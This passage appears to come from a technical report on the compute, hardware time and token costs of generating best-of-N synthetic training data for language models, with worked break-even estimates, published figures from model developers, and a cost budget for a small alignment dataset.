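Instead of training on best-of-N data, a developer can run best-of-N on every user query. Suppose the generator and student are the same size, and the student learns to match best-of-N quality with a single response. Training then saves $N - 1$ responses per query. Generating the data took $N$ responses per training prompt, so at $N = 16$ the savings equal the generation compute after about 1.07 queries per training prompt. Training for two epochs takes as much compute as six more responses per prompt, which raises the figure to about 1.5.

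For 100,000 training prompts, this is 147,000 queries, which a service with a million queries a day would reach in less than four hours.

A real student will probably learn only part of the improvement. If its single answers are as good as best-of-M from the original model, for some $M$ smaller than $N$, training saves only $M - 1$ responses per query. The number of queries needed per training prompt is then

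$$\frac{N + 3E}{M - 1}$$

The table applies this to best-of-16 data and two epochs, assuming normally distributed scores.

| The student's single answer matches | Share of the best-of-16 gain | Queries to break even, per training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 100% | 1.5 |
| Best-of-4 | 58% | 7.3 |
| Best-of-2 | 32% | 22 |

In the last row, the service with a million daily queries still breaks even in just over two days. A specialized tool with a few hundred queries a day would take about twenty years, so its developer should sample at deployment or use a much smaller training set.

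If users need the full quality of best-of-16, a student that matches best-of-4 can reach it by drawing four candidates per query and keeping the best, because the best of four best-of-4 responses is a best-of-16 response. This saves 12 responses per query, so the compute saved equals the compute spent on training after 1.8 queries per training prompt. Partial learning is therefore less of a problem for a developer who is willing to combine training with best-of-N sampling at inference.

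If the selected data doesn't improve the student, or the only gain is in the reward model's score, no number of queries will make up for the compute used to generate it. A developer should measure how much the student improves after training on a small dataset before generating a large one.

### Why GPU hours differ from FLOPs

FLOP counts understate how much hardware time generation takes. The hardware reads the model's parameters from memory each time it produces one more token for each response in a batch. In training, it processes all the tokens of a response at once, so it spends a larger share of its time calculating.

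*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian language model, puts hardware utilization in post-training well below 10%. It attributes this to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronization, evaluation and small batches. If training ran at 40% of the hardware's peak speed and generation at 10%, the worked example's generation-to-training ratio of 23 in FLOPs would become 93 in GPU hours.

Jiang and colleagues timed generation and training separately. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, generating one response per problem took 3 hours 30 minutes and training on the responses took 1 hour 10 minutes. For an 8-billion-parameter student that served as its own teacher, generation took 4 hours 20 minutes and training took 5 hours 20 minutes. By the FLOP rules, training should have taken at least twice as long as generation in both cases.

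Uneven response lengths can waste further time if a batch has to wait for its longest response, because the hardware that has finished shorter ones sits idle. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an average length of 14,628 tokens and a maximum of about 32,000 during reinforcement learning, so waiting for the longest response would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. The developers avoided this with continuous batching, which starts a new response as soon as another finishes.

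### Why the token count is not the whole price

Developers pay for commercial models by the token, usually less for input than for output. Doubleword's *Synthetic Data Generation* lists January 2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Doubleword's own prices for Qwen 235B, an open model, were $0.15 and $0.55. Doubleword sells the Qwen service in this comparison, and prices change quickly, so it is worth checking current ones.

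Its example shows how much the cost depends on the choice of model. Generating and filtering 10,000 customer-support conversations took 11.5 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. At the listed prices, this costs $155 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $6 with Qwen 235B. The comparison doesn't include student models trained on each model's conversations, so it doesn't show which dataset is worth more.

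A budget counted in queries, like the one Chan and colleagues use, doesn't account for large differences in output length. A reasoning model may write 4,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, and providers generally charge for all 5,000 as output. If the developer keeps only the answer, each token in the dataset costs five times the listed price, before counting the cost of selection.

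Caching reduces the processing that long instructions add. Suppose every prompt includes 5,000 tokens of written principles, and the generator writes 64 candidates of 1,000 tokens each. Without caching, the system processes the principles again for every candidate, reading 320,000 tokens to write 64,000. With caching, it stores its calculations for the shared text and reuses them, so it processes the principles only once per prompt. The total falls from 384,000 tokens to 69,000.

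The same technique reduces the compute needed for tree search, because branches share the text before they split. It also helps methods that restart a failed response partway through. *R$^3$L* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that has the model reflect on a failed attempt and retry from an intermediate point. In its most compute-intensive setting, a training step took 774 seconds, compared with 1,148 for GRPO, which generates every response from the beginning.

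Many providers charge less for batches that they can take up to a day to process. This suits best-of-N, which needs one batch to write all the candidates and another to score them. It suits sequential methods less well, because each stage has to wait for the one before. Doubleword points out that three dependent stages with a 24-hour limit can take three days. At that rate, the six-step pipeline for Anthropic's advice dataset could take six days. A tree search with 200 passes per prompt, as in STAIR, could take more than six months, so in practice it needs immediate responses at full price or its own hardware.

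### Stopping at the first success

A developer with a reliable verifier who needs only one correct response per prompt can stop drawing as soon as one passes. With success rate $p$ and a limit of $N$ draws, the expected number is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

If sampling stops at the first correct response, with a limit of 16, the expected number of draws is 2 for a prompt the generator solves half the time, 8.1 for one it solves 10% of the time and 14.9 for one it solves 1% of the time. Compared with always drawing 16, that is 88% fewer draws on the first prompt and 7% fewer on the last. The expected quality of the kept response doesn't change, but the dataset loses the benefit of several solutions per problem.

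Reinforcement learning needs a different stopping rule, because a group of responses that are all correct or all wrong teaches GRPO nothing. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) proposes drawing responses one at a time until both outcomes have appeared, and abandoning the prompt after $m$ identical results. The expected number of draws is

$$1 + \sum_{n=1}^{m-1} \left[p^n + (1-p)^n\right]$$

If the developer gives up after eight identical results, a prompt with a 50% success rate takes about three draws to assess and one with a 90% success rate takes about six. Drawing a full group before discarding it would take 16.

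Dropping prompts the model has already mastered also saves compute. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), permanently removing them cut the average number of responses per training step by 23%, from 33,379 to 25,676, with almost no change in peak accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a larger saving from adapting the number of responses to each prompt. Compute per step fell from 3,627 to 1,811 petaFLOPs and time per step fell by 44%, while the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 34.0% to 34.5%.

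Using less compute per training step reduces total compute only if the model doesn't need many more steps. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure efficiency by the total compute needed to reach a given quality. Of the 80 methods they compared, only 12 were reported to reduce both the compute per response and the number of responses needed for learning.

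### Stopping weak candidates partway through

The rules so far determine when to stop drawing new responses, but they let each response finish. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) distinguishes these rules from methods that cut off a response in progress, and notes that a developer can combine the two.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model to cut off weak candidates. The method starts far more responses than the GPU could finish, because short partial responses take up little memory. When the memory is nearly full, it scores the partial responses with the reward model and drops a fixed share with the lowest scores. It repeats this until the remaining responses are complete, then picks the one with the highest score.

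The saving can be large even with a modest number of candidates. Suppose a developer starts 16 responses that would each run to 1,000 tokens, drops the worse half after 250 tokens, and drops half of the rest after 500. The generator produces 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000 and still finishes four responses.

The method works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every response whose early score was below that of the eventual best response would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still produced that best response. This is an ideal case, since in practice no one knows the best response's early score in advance.

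With Llama 3 8B, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of speculative rejection, because the researchers wrote an efficient implementation of it but ran best-of-N with a standard software library.

GPT-4 Turbo also compared the responses with those of best-of-120. On average across three generators, speculative rejection won 66% of the time and best-of-3,840 won 63%. But for Mistral 7B, speculative rejection won 69% and best-of-3,840 won 76%. The gain was small for the instruction-tuned Llama model, whose responses were shorter and left less to cut.

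Early scores seem to be informative in tree search too. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports that paths with a low first-step score rarely reach an acceptable final score. The paper uses this to end hopeless searches sooner, since waiting until every branch looked hopeless ended only about 5% of searches early.

For alignment data, early rejection could change what the student learns. In Sun and colleagues' example, a user asks for help hacking a bank account, and a response that opens with a firm refusal scores well immediately. A response that first considers what the user wants may score poorly until it reaches its conclusion, so early rejection would favor responses that open with a safe answer over those that reason their way to one. A developer can test for this by finishing a sample of the rejected candidates and checking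 how many would have been selected.

### What developers have reported

*DeepSeek-R1* gives one of the clearest breakdowns of compute use. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours. The reinforcement learning run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model trained without example conversations, took 101,000 GPU hours, and the later training of R1 took 41,000. The fine-tuning dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens, of which about 4.1 billion are in reasoning examples.

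At *DeepSeek-R1*'s assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the data cost roughly $2.50 per million reasoning tokens kept. That figure includes generating the candidates that the developers discarded, but not paying the human annotators who checked some of the non-reasoning data.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that preparing data for Olmo 3 produced about as much carbon emissions as all the final training runs, at 675 and 647 tonnes respectively. Generating synthetic data and testing which prompts were hard enough for reinforcement learning took about 4.9 million GPU hours, compared with 1.5 million for the training runs. Emissions are a better comparison than GPU hours because the data generation ran on less powerful chips.

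Reinforcement learning was the most expensive part of post-training for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Generating responses took 87% of the energy used in its final preference training and reinforcement learning. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers used 20 machines to generate responses and eight to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting.

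Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per training step. They measured 49% for ordinary responses and 58% for longer reasoning. Online reinforcement learning needs new responses throughout training because each update changes the model, so older responses soon stop representing what it would write. A developer can generate a fixed dataset once and reuse it, as DeepSeek did for its smaller models.

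A short reinforcement learning run can still take less compute than supervised fine-tuning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,200 GPU hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the 40-step reinforcement learning run behind the released model. These figures leave out discarded runs and experiments.

Synthetic pretraining datasets can be larger still. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens in experiments on rewriting web text. Hugging Face, where most of them work, reports that the whole effort took 12.7 GPU-years (about 111,000 GPU hours) and that the finished dataset has 486 billion tokens. At that scale, generating even a second candidate for every text would take a large amount of extra compute.

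### The budget for a small alignment dataset

Anthropic's advice dataset, which reduced misbehavior as much as a far larger set of traps, had 3 million tokens. A best-of-64 dataset of that size requires generating about 192 million tokens. The table estimates the cost for 3,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It assumes the generator and the judge both read 5,000 tokens of principles with each candidate, and the judge writes a 200-token verdict.

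| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the candidates | 192 million output | $2,880 |
| Principles in the generator's prompt | 960 million input | $2,880 |
| Judge reads the candidates | 192 million input | $576 |
| Judge reads the principles | 960 million input | $2,880 |
| Judge writes its verdicts | 38 million output | $576 |
| Total | | $9,792 |

If the developer processes the principles only once per prompt and reuses them for free, the total falls to about $4,100. Providers usually charge a reduced price for cached text rather than nothing, so the real figure would be somewhat higher. At Doubleword's January price for Qwen 235B, everything in the table would cost about $440 without caching. Adding 4,000 tokens of discarded reasoning before each response would raise the cost of writing the candidates from $2,880 to $14,400.

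Training on the resulting responses takes very little compute. Two epochs on 3 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter student take about 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, which a single modern GPU running at 400 trillion FLOPs per second finishes in roughly twelve minutes.

These are small sums for a company that trains large models. For the alignment dataset, reducing N from 64 to 16 saves $2,160 on writing candidates, which is hardly worth the effort if the extra candidates improve the student at all. Generating 64 candidates per example for a dataset the size of DeepSeek's would take about 276 billion tokens, or $4.1 million at $15 per million tokens. At that scale, a smaller N or a less expensive generator would save a lot of money.

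The scarcer inputs are good prompts, a trustworthy selector, and evaluation. More candidates can't make up for prompts that miss the situations where the model misbehaves, and if the judge has the wrong standard, more candidates may make the data worse. Doubleword estimates that human annotation costs $1 to $5 per sample, so the $2,160 could instead pay people to check roughly 400 to 2,000 responses. Experts on difficult ethical cases would cost more, but even a few hundred checks could show whether the judge's choices are sound.

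Evaluation can easily take more compute than generating the data. A developer needs about 2,300 test episodes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and a 1% rate of misbehavior at the usual 5% significance level. At 5,000 tokens per episode, running this one test on models trained on twenty versions of a dataset takes 230 million tokens. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics and coding experiments, evaluating the 1.7-billion-parameter student took about 8.5 hours, while generating its basic dataset and training on it took 4 hours 40 minutes.

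Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and comparisons took 82% of all GPU hours used to develop Olmo 3, excluding data generation. For preference training with DPO, the figure was 97%, because the final runs were short and the developers tried many alternatives first.

A developer can generate one pool of 64 candidates per prompt and build four training sets from it without generating more: the best of the first four, the best of the first 16, the best of all 64, and one chosen at random. Training a student on each set shows whether selection helps and whether a larger N adds anything.
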